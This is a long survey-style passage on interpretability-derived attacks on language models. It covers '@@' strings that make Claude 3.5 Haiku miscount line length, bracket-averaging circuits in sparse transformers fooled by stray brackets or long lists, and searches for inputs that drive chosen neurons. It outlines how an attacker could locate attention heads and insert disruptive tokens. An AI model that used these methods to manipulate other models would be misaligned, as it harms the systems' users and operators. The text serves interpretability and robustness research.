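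The aluminum prompt is also a borderline case. The two lines before the last one have 49 and 47 characters, and the next word would have brought them to 53 and 55, so the width could be anywhere from 49 to 52. Adding "aluminum" brings the last line to 51. An error of two or three characters could be enough to change the prediction, and the probes that read Haiku's count are typically off by about five. A pair that works here might have no effect on a line where the next word clearly doesn't fit.

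### Asking which text is shorter

In the aluminum prompt, the model compares lengths without being asked to. Gurnee and colleagues also asked Haiku, in multiple-choice questions, which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting @@ into one of the texts could change the answer, and the effect persisted when they swapped the order of the choices.

The model's answer depended on how much text came after @@. Take a hypothetical option A with 30 characters and option B with 24. If @@ appears in A with 15 characters after it, a count that starts at @@ gives 15, and the model should wrongly choose A as the shorter option. If 26 characters come after it, the count gives 26, and the model should choose B. The researchers report that when the text after @@ was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as the shorter one.

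This is the best evidence that @@ causes a miscount. If the string only made the text look like code, the answer shouldn't depend on the number of characters after it. However, the researchers don't say how often the pattern held, and they describe their explanation, that the model misapplies a habit learned from diffs, as one possible interpretation.

The errors in these experiments are misplaced line breaks and wrong answers about which phrase is shorter, which few people would have a reason to cause. The method could matter more, because it gives a practical way to look for targeted inputs. An attacker could find an attention head that a behaviour depends on, search ordinary text for other tokens it attends to, and insert those tokens where they don't belong. This case doesn't show whether heads behind more consequential behaviour can be disrupted as effectively in this way.

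It may be possible to find a disruptive string without knowing about the heads. The researchers found @@ by analyzing the mechanism, but they found the other six pairs by testing 180 strings and comparing the results. Someone who could see only the model's output probabilities could have found all seven by the same kind of testing, although they would not have known why the strings worked.

### The same curve in open models

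Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it. Several groups have instead looked for the count in models that anyone can download. The broadest search is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested models from five families. For some of these models, the table gives the share of newlines the model predicted correctly, the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best, the probe's R² at that layer, and the share of the variance between counts that three dimensions explain there.

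| Model | Newlines correct (%) | Best layer | R² | Variance in three dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20 (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1 | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8 | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9 | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9 |

Even the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse than Pythia 410M. T-Tech therefore attributes the gap to training data, particularly the amount of wrapped text in it. The count is slightly easier to read from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one places far more newlines correctly. A model evidently has to infer the line width as well as store the count, and then use both.

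In the stronger models, the average vectors form a smooth curve like Haiku's. Features from sparse autoencoders respond to limited ranges of the character count, as Haiku's ten features do. One such feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near 62 characters. Automatic descriptions of these features often omitted their role in counting.

Unlike in Anthropic's results, the best layer in T-Tech's was never among the first two, and three dimensions usually held most of the variance, whereas it took six to hold 95 per cent in Haiku. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, while every line in T-Tech's documents had the same 150-character limit. A token 110 characters into a line therefore always had 40 left, so probing could not separate the count from the space remaining. In the stronger models, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters,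 close to T-Tech's limit.

T-Tech's evidence is correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the count. They also found the count most readable at layer 5, where three dimensions held 96.8 per cent of the variance. Removing those dimensions increased the model's average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

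Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the model by training a small set of added weights to move the representation at layer 5 closer to an ideal helix, a curve that circles at a steady rate while it advances. Although they did not score the model's predictions during this training, the average error across widths up to 300 characters fell from 13.5 to 7.3. Ordinary training on the text itself reduced it to 4.6.

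This is good evidence that the count matters, but the helix is not the whole mechanism. When the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell no lower than 12.9. At widths up to 150, removing the dimensions of the idealised helix also had little effect, although removing the three main dimensions of the model's own curve did a lot of damage. The helix that probes recover therefore overlaps only partly with what the model uses. It also fits long lines less well. An ideal helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in the model's count representation between 20 and 150 characters, but only 18 per cent when the range extended to 300.

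A third study, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), found a similar mechanism in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, doing a different task. The model was asked to write sentences with a set number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded more strongly as the sentence approached its target length, each over its own range, like Haiku's boundary heads. The vectors for current position and target length lie on matching curves, with the same ringing. The study extends the finding to another company's model, but it is not an independent replication because two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

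The same heads are active when the text only implies a length. In one experiment, a prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, each between backticks, followed by a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The model evidently stored the target length at the closing backticks, much as Haiku stores line width at newlines.

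Two of the seven pairs that disrupted Haiku contain backticks, and most of the others also act as delimiters. If Haiku stores lengths at delimiters in general, a stray delimiter in a line of prose could supply a false length as well as a false starting point. This is speculation, since the two results come from different models and tasks.

None of the three studies of open models reports trying @@ or the other disruptive pairs. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to test first, because its character count is easy to read at layer 5 and its line breaks depend on that count. A researcher could insert @@ into wrapped prose, check whether the count fell to the number of characters after @@, and then restore the correct count to see whether the newline returned.

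## Quote and bracket circuits in small sparse transformers

The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku saw @@ draw attention heads to the wrong token, but they didn't report whether this made the character count wrong. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI followed a similar failure further into the model. They trained small transformers with so few connections that a person can trace a simple behaviour from input to output. One circuit uses an average to decide how to close a list. From this, they predicted that two ways of writing code would make the model close the list wrongly, and both did.

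### Training with one weight in a thousand

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues forced most of these connection weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This discourages superposition, because spreading one feature over many channels would use up connections the model needs for other things.

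After each ordinary training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the permitted number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero at a time. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives the reason for restricting the weights as well. Sparse weights guarantee that most features have no connection to one another, whereas sparse activations mean only that each feature is rarely active.

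Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they read at most 256 tokens at a time. The training text was Python code generated by GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it alone. They attached an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation over the training text. An optimiser adjusted the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 0.86.

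At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted Python equally well overall. Removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both.

### A circuit that closes strings

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. After code such as `print("hello`, the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The parenthesis and the opening quote form one token, so the circuit only has to find that token and copy its type:

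1. The first MLP layer reads the opening token and writes to two channels of the residual stream. Channel 985, the quote detector, is positive for both types of quote. Channel 460, the type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type classifier as its value. Its query is the same positive number at every token, so later tokens attend to the opening quote.
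3. The head copies the type to the last token. A positive value makes `")` more likely, and a negative value makes `')` more likely.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The paper's text calls the detector and the classifier neurons, but its diagram shows them as residual channels that two neurons write to. A later study of the same circuit, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), describes one neuron as active on double quotes and the other as active on single quotes. The detector would then be roughly the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and the classifier the difference between them. This reading accounts for all nine connections: one into each neuron, four from the neurons to the two channels, one from each channel into the head, and one out of the head.

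As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text has 20 tokens and the opening quote gets a match score of 6 while every other token gets 0. The opening quote receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19), or 95 per cent, of the attention. If its value is +1 and the other values are 0, the head's output is 0.95. If each unit of output adds 6 to the log-odds of `")` over `')`, the model gives `")` a probability of 99.7 per cent.

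Unlike the 2015 quote cell, which had to stay on throughout a quotation, no unit in this circuit has to hold its value between the two marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the nine connections can do the task without the rest of the model, and the model fails without them. Gao and colleagues also tested part of the description on ordinary code by fixing the query at a constant value. This raised the loss over all the training text by about a sixth as much as zeroing the query did, so the query's variation matters little.

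Throughout the training text, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is unusually clean. The head can still attend to the opening quote after a string closes, so the nine connections don't explain why the channel returns to zero. The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and some of the other 32 may be responsible.

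A text could probably be written to mislead this mechanism, though Gao and colleagues don't report trying one. If two single-quoted strings come before a double-quoted one and all three opening quotes have the same match score, the head averages −1, −1 and +1, and the probability of `")` in the example above falls to 12 per cent. If the latest opening quote scores 9 and the other two score 6, it receives most of the attention and the probability returns to 99 per cent. Gao and colleagues mention that some key channels grow throughout the text, which favours recent tokens, but they don't say whether this one does.

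In an experiment meant to connect sparse models to dense ones, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with learned maps called bridges that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They gave the models a double-quoted string and shifted the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single quote. When they passed this change through the bridge to the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, but the first is good evidence that the dense model also represents and uses the quote type.

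### Counting brackets by averaging

In a second task, the model must tell a flat list from a nested one. After `row = [a, b, c`, one closing bracket finishes the list. After `grid = [ [a, b], [c, d`, the model should produce a token made of two closing brackets, one for the inner list and one for the outer.

The circuit for this task has three stages. An opening bracket's embedding writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into one value channel, the bracket detector, which is active at each opening bracket. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it weights all earlier tokens equally and averages the detector's activation over the text. It writes the result to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth.

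If the text so far has n tokens, of which k are opening brackets, and the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the average is

s = (1/n) × (1 + 1 + … + 1 + 0 + … + 0) = k/n

A second head, in layer 4, turns this number into a yes-or-no answer. It uses s as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant that can take attention away from the tokens. Nearly all the attention goes to the sink when s is small, and the head writes almost nothing. When s is large, attention moves to the tokens, and the head writes a signal that makes two closing brackets more likely.

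To see how sharp the change can be, suppose that every token has a match score of 120s and the sink has a score of 15. With 20 tokens, their combined share of the attention is

20e^(120s) / (20e^(120s) + e¹⁵)

This is 0.2 per cent at s = 0.05 and 99.8 per cent at s = 0.15, and it passes 50 per cent at the threshold, s = 0.10. With 60 tokens, the threshold would be 0.09, so treating it as fixed is a reasonable simplification.

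The circuit uses the average as a substitute for nesting depth. The average is based on a count of opening brackets divided by the length of the text, and nothing is subtracted from the count when a bracket closes. This works on short lists because a nested list contains more opening brackets than a flat list of the same length. The LSTM cells that learned to count brackets both added and subtracted, so unlike this circuit, they could return to zero when the brackets balanced.

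### Two ways to mislead the average

Someone can change k/n without changing the list's real depth by raising k or n. The table uses a fixed threshold of 0.10 and invented token counts.

| Text | k | n | k/n | Closing brackets predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one | one |
| A nested list with two rows | 3 | 20 | 0.15 | two | two |
| A comment with two unmatched opening brackets, then the flat list | 3 | 27 | 0.11 | two | one |
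| A nested list with two long rows | 3 | 60 | 0.05 | one | two |

The third text contains a distractor. Python ignores comments, so the brackets in the comment have no bearing on the list, but the averaging head gives them the same weight as any other token. If the comment adds m opening brackets and c other tokens to a flat list of n tokens, the reading passes a threshold θ when

(1 + m) / (n + m + c) > θ

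With n = 20, c = 5 and θ = 0.10, this requires m to be above 1.67, so the minimum is two brackets.

The last text dilutes the short nested list's three opening brackets by spreading them over 60 tokens. A nested list with k opening brackets looks flat once n is greater than k/θ, which is 30 tokens here.

A longer list doesn't always have this effect, because it can also grow by adding rows, each with its own opening bracket. If every row has t tokens, k/n approaches 1/t as rows are added. With 7 tokens per row, the reading settles near 0.14 and stays above the threshold however many rows there are. With 15 tokens per row, it settles near 0.07 and the model should fail.

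### What happened in the model

Both predictions held. With a suitable comment before a flat list, the model predicted two closing brackets. On long enough nested lists, it predicted one. Gao and colleagues state that they used the full, unpruned model for the long lists. They also recorded channel 1249 and report that the failures followed its activation exactly. They don't report in the text how often either kind of input causes a wrong prediction.

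The long-list failure fits the definition of an exploit better than any earlier case. The researchers derived the input from the mechanism and saw the activation change as expected and the output change with it. They don't report the remaining check, which is to restore channel 1249 to its value for a short nested list. The channel's value on a long list is wrong only if the channel represents nesting depth, as the researchers say. If it represents the density of opening brackets, the value is correct, and the error comes from comparing it with a threshold that suits shorter lists.

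Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. This makes the result more useful, because a weakness found in an easily interpreted model carried over to models that are harder to interpret. But it doesn't show that the dense models also take an average, since they could fail simply because such lists were rare in training.

Dense models also make other errors with brackets. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested models on code that had to end with one to four closing parentheses. GPT-2 XL was always right when the answer was one or two and never right when it was three or four. Llama 2 7B was always right on three but only 1 per cent of the time on four, where Pythia 6.9B was right 83 per cent of the time. According to the paper's subtitle, such errors happen when "faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones". Many of the heads and neurons in these models promote an answer both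 when it is right and when it is wrong. This explanation is quite different from one based on a single diluted average, and the long-list result in dense models is compatible with either.

### The criticism of pruning

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Drori (2026) questioned whether circuits found this way show how the full model works. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and wrote a new version of the pruning code. The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that many of them were unfaithful, meaning that they did not do the task in the same way as the full model.

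The first came from a nonsense task in which the pruned model had to follow text such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No ordinary text follows this rule, so there is no reason to expect the full model to contain a circuit for it. Pruning still found one with about 30 nodes and an accuracy above 95 per cent. The real version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

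In one circuit for the real pronoun task, the pruned head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, while the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The pruned version worked because it kept only value channels that were nearly inactive on all tokens except names. The circuit therefore left out the step that locates the name in the full model.

Individual nodes also changed meaning between the pruned and full models. One node marked questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. Someone who named the node from the circuit diagram would have mislabeled it for the full model, which was the one they wanted to understand.

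For anyone who wants to exploit a circuit, Drori's most important result is about new inputs. Drori used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. The two people had different genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged". The full model was right on 81 per cent of such prompts, so it cannot have relied on the second rule.

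Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the wrong rule. An attacker who trusted such a circuit would expect the full model to fail whenever both people were men, but the full model usually answers those prompts correctly.

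### How pruning can create a circuit

Part of the explanation is the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Suppose 50 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total of 5, and the whole vector has length 10. After normalisation, the share pointing towards the right answer is 0.5. A pruned circuit that keeps only five of these nodes adds 0.5. If removing everything else has reduced the vector's length to 1, the share is again 0.5, so the five nodes appear to contribute as much as all 50 did in the full model.

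When Drori held the rescaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so the rescaling is only part of the problem. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of an image model, uses a pruning method that prevents the rescaling from enlarging the pruned signal. The method also trains the switches to reproduce the full model's decisions, including its mistakes, whereas the usual method rewards correct answers.

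The optimiser can also succeed by removing nodes whose removal has side effects that happen to produce the answer it needs. It has thousands of nodes to choose from, and every removal changes the result. In the comments on Drori's post, one reader proposed a stricter test in which an adversary decides which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off. A circuit would pass only if it worked whatever the adversary chose.

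These results may not apply directly to the quote and bracket circuits. Drori's models had two layers and were trained on stories. He set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. He criticized the pruning algorithm and took no position on whether sparse training is worthwhile.

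### Replies and earlier concessions

Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a formal reply. One commenter on the post said that the opposite usually happened in "our experiments", where setting pruned nodes to their averages gave smaller circuits than setting them to zero. But the commenter praised the evidence that nodes change their behaviour after pruning.

The original paper's appendix had already reported that the circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, researchers should be able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with its value on any other text, and to swap any two values that they say mean the same thing. In early tests, random replacement was a much harder standard to meet than fixing nodes at their averages.

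Gao and colleagues nevertheless argued that using averages was unlikely to make the models look more interpretable than they are, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. Drori's evidence weighs against them mainly on this point. Unusual activations may well do harm on average, but the optimiser doesn't choose nodes at random, so it can find the exceptions that help. It found the nonsense circuit when it was rewarded for a result the full model never produces.

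Their other reason for confidence is that removing the circuit from the full model badly damages its performance on the task. This rules out circuits made of nodes the model never uses for the task. But it doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the full model as in the pruned one, and it can miss other nodes that do the same job. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts from another small model. On average, circuits of 20 neurons closely reproduced the full model's prediction. Removing them typically cut the probability of the right word to about an eighth, but for some prompts much of it remained, which suggests that other neurons support the same word.

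The bracket model has a duplicate of this kind. An attention head in layer 3 performs essentially the same count as one in layer 2, and both layers write to channel 1249. To get a simpler circuit, Gao and colleagues removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's. They checked this by replacing layer 3's contribution in the full model with a multiple of layer 2's plus a constant. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero.

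### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights without pruning the model. They sampled weights from its MLP layers and, for each one, set it to zero in the full model, recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places.

They tested each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function applied. If E₀ is the normal loss, E₁ is the loss without the weight, and E_f is the loss when the weight works only in the described places, then

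recovery = 1 − (E_f − E₀) / (E₁ − E₀)

A recovery of 1 means the described places account for the weight's whole effect. The researchers also calculated recovery for all the other places, where it should be close to 0. For example, they described one weight in Gao and colleagues' model as mattering at the Python words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight only at those words gave a recovery of 1, and restoring it everywhere else gave 0. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if its recovery was at least 0.75 at the described places and at most 0.25 elsewhere, and if the described places made up no more than half of the text.

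On ten fresh samples of text, 15.0 per cent of the nonzero weights reliably passed in Gao and colleagues' model, 9.6 per cent in Drori's sparse model, 1.5 per cent in Drori's dense model and 0.4 per cent in the smallest Pythia model. The abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which doesn't match these figures. The exact rates depend on which language model writes the functions, but the sparse models scored higher with all four that the researchers tried.

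This supports the claim that sparse training makes the parts of a model easier to interpret, and Drori's objections to pruning don't apply to it. But it concerns single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured when a weight matters, which they say doesn't reveal what the weight computes. Most of the functions they obtained look at a single token, and few look further than two or three.

One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the chance of a closing quote where the string should continue. No function that used only the current token could describe this weight, and the best one scored −0.98. When functions could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score rose to 0.83. Strings are often longer than eight tokens, so the method can miss weights whose role depends on something opened much earlier.

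### Whether the predicted failures answer the criticism

Gao and colleagues' results partly answer Drori's criticism, but only for the bracket circuit. Drori's most serious objection is that a pruned circuit can behave unlike the full model on inputs outside the pruning task. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict errors on such inputs, and the full model made them. A circuit that implemented the wrong rule, as many did in Drori's runs, would probably have led them to the wrong inputs. The match between the errors and channel 1249 is stronger support because it ties the failure to a particular part of the full model.

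The predictions were not very specific, though. Many models that don't average anything would also do worse on long lists, and stray brackets could cause errors for several reasons. The long-list attack also worked on dense models, which may use some other method, so its success is weaker evidence for this circuit.

Sharper tests could distinguish a simple average from general confusion. If only k/n matters, matched pairs of brackets in earlier code should mislead the model as much as unmatched ones, provided the opening brackets are the same tokens. The model should also fail on long nested lists when their rows are long and succeed when their rows are short, even if the total number of tokens is the same.

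The two attacks should also cancel each other. The diluted nested list in the table has 3 opening brackets in 60 tokens, which gives a reading of 0.05. Adding a comment in front of it with 5 unmatched brackets and 5 other tokens would raise the reading to 8/70, or 0.11, and the model should again give the correct two closing brackets. The added comment would be unlikely to help if the model were merely confused by length and clutter. Other researchers can try this, since the weights of the bracket model are available through OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

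Gao and colleagues checked the parts of the string-closing circuit against ordinary code, but they don't report using it to predict errors on new inputs. For most of the other tasks, they report only circuit sizes. The claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller therefore depends on the pruning method that Drori criticised. He suggests repeating the comparison with a method that also measures faithfulness.

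### Size and cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered irregularly through its matrices. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the extra computation, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

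The tasks, like the models, are limited. Each has two possible answers in a short piece of Python, and the researchers chose three for close study because they looked simple. Even the bracket circuit is hard to isolate without knowing the task in advance. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

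Gao and colleagues propose two ways around the cost. One is to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for mechanisms that also occur in larger dense models. The other is to use bridges to study one narrow behaviour in a large model, such as deception or refusal. So far they have tried bridges only on small models and simple tasks, such as choosing which quotation mark closes a string.

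## Building inputs that drive a chosen neuron

Gao and colleagues had traced the circuit that averages brackets, so they could predict that long nested lists would mislead their model. For most neurons in language models, nobody has traced such a circuit. To raise one of these neurons' activation, someone can instead write a sentence that matches a description of what activates it, or run a program that searches for suitable text. Researchers have tried both methods, but they have mostly measured either the neuron's activation or the model's output, and an exploit has to change both.

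### Writing a sentence to fit a description

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas and then edited sentences to make the formulas true. Their text model classifies pairs of sentences rather than predicting the next word. It decides whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). An LSTM encodes the sentences, and two 1,024-neuron layers then turn the encodings into an answer. They studied the second layer, where each neuron has one activation per sentence pair.

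They ran 10,000 sentence pairs through the classifier and counted a neuron as on when its activation was above zero. Their formulas use AND, OR and NOT to combine simple tests, such as whether the hypothesis contains a certain word or whether the two sentences share more than half their words. To score a formula, they divided the number of pairs for which the neuron was on and the formula was true by the number for which at least one of these held. For example, if the neuron is on for 100 pairs, the formula is true for 80, and both hold for 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The search began with single tests and repeatedly extended the ten best formulas.

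The best short formula for unit 39 is that the hypothesis contains "nobody", with three exceptions that depend on the premise. It scores 0.465, so the neuron and the formula disagree on more than half of the pairs where the neuron fires or the formula is true. Mu and Andreas still used the formula to write an input that the classifier got wrong. Given the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", the classifier correctly answered entailment. They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". This made the correct answer neutral, because the premise doesn't rule out other cooks, but the classifier answered contradiction.

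The classifier's weights show how one neuron could do this. The last step multiplies unit 39's activation by −0.117 for entailment, −0.053 for neutral and 0.047 for contradiction. The paper's examples for other neurons in this layer have activations between 19 and 32. At an activation of 30, unit 39 would add 30 × (0.047 + 0.117), or 4.9, to the log-odds of contradiction over entailment, and 3.0 to those of contradiction over neutral. That could overturn a fairly confident answer. But Mu and Andreas don't report the unit's activation for this edit, only the predictions, and other neurons may also respond to "nobody".

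Mu and Andreas give four such edits and no success rate. Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis, to activate a neuron for couch-related words, also changed the answer from entailment to contradiction. In the other two examples, the prediction stayed the same and only the correct answer changed. In one, the premise described a woman reaching down into a golf hole, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is sitting down. After they deleted the part about reaching, nothing ruled out her sitting, but the classifier still answered contradiction. This is an error, but it is weaker evidence that a writer can control the output through the neuron.

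Someone might have found the "nobody" edit without looking at any neuron, since earlier research had listed "nobody" among the words most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. Mu and Andreas also edited pictures to fool an image classifier, and the results suggest some edits exploit patterns in the training data while others exploit one network. Making the water in a swimming hole blue changed the answer to "grotto" in several networks, but pasting an igloo into a corridor did not work across networks.

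The neurons that are easiest to describe may also be the easiest to exploit. In the sentence classifier, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the classifier was on the pairs that activated that neuron (correlation −0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that a formula this simple can only describe a shortcut, because the task requires more than checking for a few words.

### Why text is harder to search than images

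A program can search for an input without any description. For images, the usual method is gradient ascent. Every pixel is a number, so the program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron, adjust all the pixels slightly to increase the neuron's activation, and repeat. This produces an image that the neuron responds to strongly.

Tokens are discrete, so there is nothing halfway between "horse" and "house". Trying every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens. The model converts each token into a vector of continuous numbers, which gradient ascent can change in small steps, but the resulting vector usually doesn't match any token.

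Rounding to the nearest token may not help either. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with one token at position 1 and another at position 5. A neuron's activation has a low, broad peak of 2 at position 1 and a tall, narrow peak of 10 at position 6, but is only 0.5 at position 5. If gradient ascent finds the tall peak, it stops at 6. Rounding then picks the token at 5, even though the token at 1 would give a higher activation.

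Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared several ways around this problem. Their model contains two GRUs trained on 566,435 image captions. One predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the picture. When they optimised the word vectors directly, the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word vector.

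They then gave every word in the vocabulary a weight at each position and optimised the weights. Each input is then a blend of words, and the best blend may work much better than any word in it. Their most successful method, the Gumbel-softmax trick, gradually forces the blend towards a single word. It adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights, divides by a temperature τ, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Without the noise, two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would keep those weights at τ = 1 but have weights of 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The noise gives the second word the larger weight 40 per cent of the time, which helps prevent it from being ruled out too early.

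This was the only method that beat a simple search through existing captions for the five-word sequence with the highest activation. For the neuron that corresponds to "race" in the next-word GRU, the best sequence from the captions was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimised sequence, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32 and also showed that the neuron responds to motorbikes, which the caption search had missed.

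Here the activation is itself an output, because each neuron in that layer holds the model's score for one possible next word. A higher score for "race" makes the word more likely unless the scores of other words rise as much. "Race" is a reasonable word to expect after a string of racing words, so the high score isn't a false reading. For the GRUs' hidden units, Poerner and colleagues measured the average activation of groups of units but didn't test whether the output changed.

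### Activations that no word can reach

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) measured how much activation a search loses by using real words. For each of 924 units in BERT, they optimised an input one word long, allowing it to be any vector, whether or not it matched a real word. They also tried every entry in BERT's vocabulary to find the real word that activated each unit most.

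The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real words produced 1.28. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long as those of the best words, so length doesn't explain the difference. They pointed in directions that no word occupies, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the closest word. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7 per cent of the units, the closest word was not the one that activated the unit most, which is the rounding problem from the one-dimensional example.

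Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT don't encode words, but they allow that the optimised vectors may be adversarial, exploiting regions of the vector space that language never uses. The units they studied, like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues, are output channels rather than MLP neurons. For someone who can only type text, the more important result is that the network can reach an activation of 42 but no single word produces it. Mishra and colleagues found a similar gap between the states that steering can create and those that prompts can reach.

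Targeting many units at once produced inputs closer to real words. For each of 100 words, the researchers selected the units that the word activated most strongly relative to each unit's maximum, then optimised an input for the whole group. With 10 units, the closest word to the result was never the original word. With 250 units, it was the original word 67 per cent of the time, because far fewer inputs strongly activate 250 units together than 10. All of these experiments measured activations, not whether BERT's predictions changed.

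### Fluent dreaming

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, searched among real tokens only. Dreaming is a name for optimising an input to activate part of a network, and a search that does nothing else usually produces gibberish. They therefore balanced activation against fluency, using the objective

L = f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation on the prompt t, and H(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy per token, which is low if the model finds the text predictable. The number λ sets how much fluency matters. Since the best value differs from neuron to neuron, their algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 and keeps one prompt for each. Every round has three steps:

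1. Gradients give a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would improve each prompt.
2. The program makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a promising alternative.
3. It runs all 256 variants through the model and, for each λ, keeps the one with the highest L.

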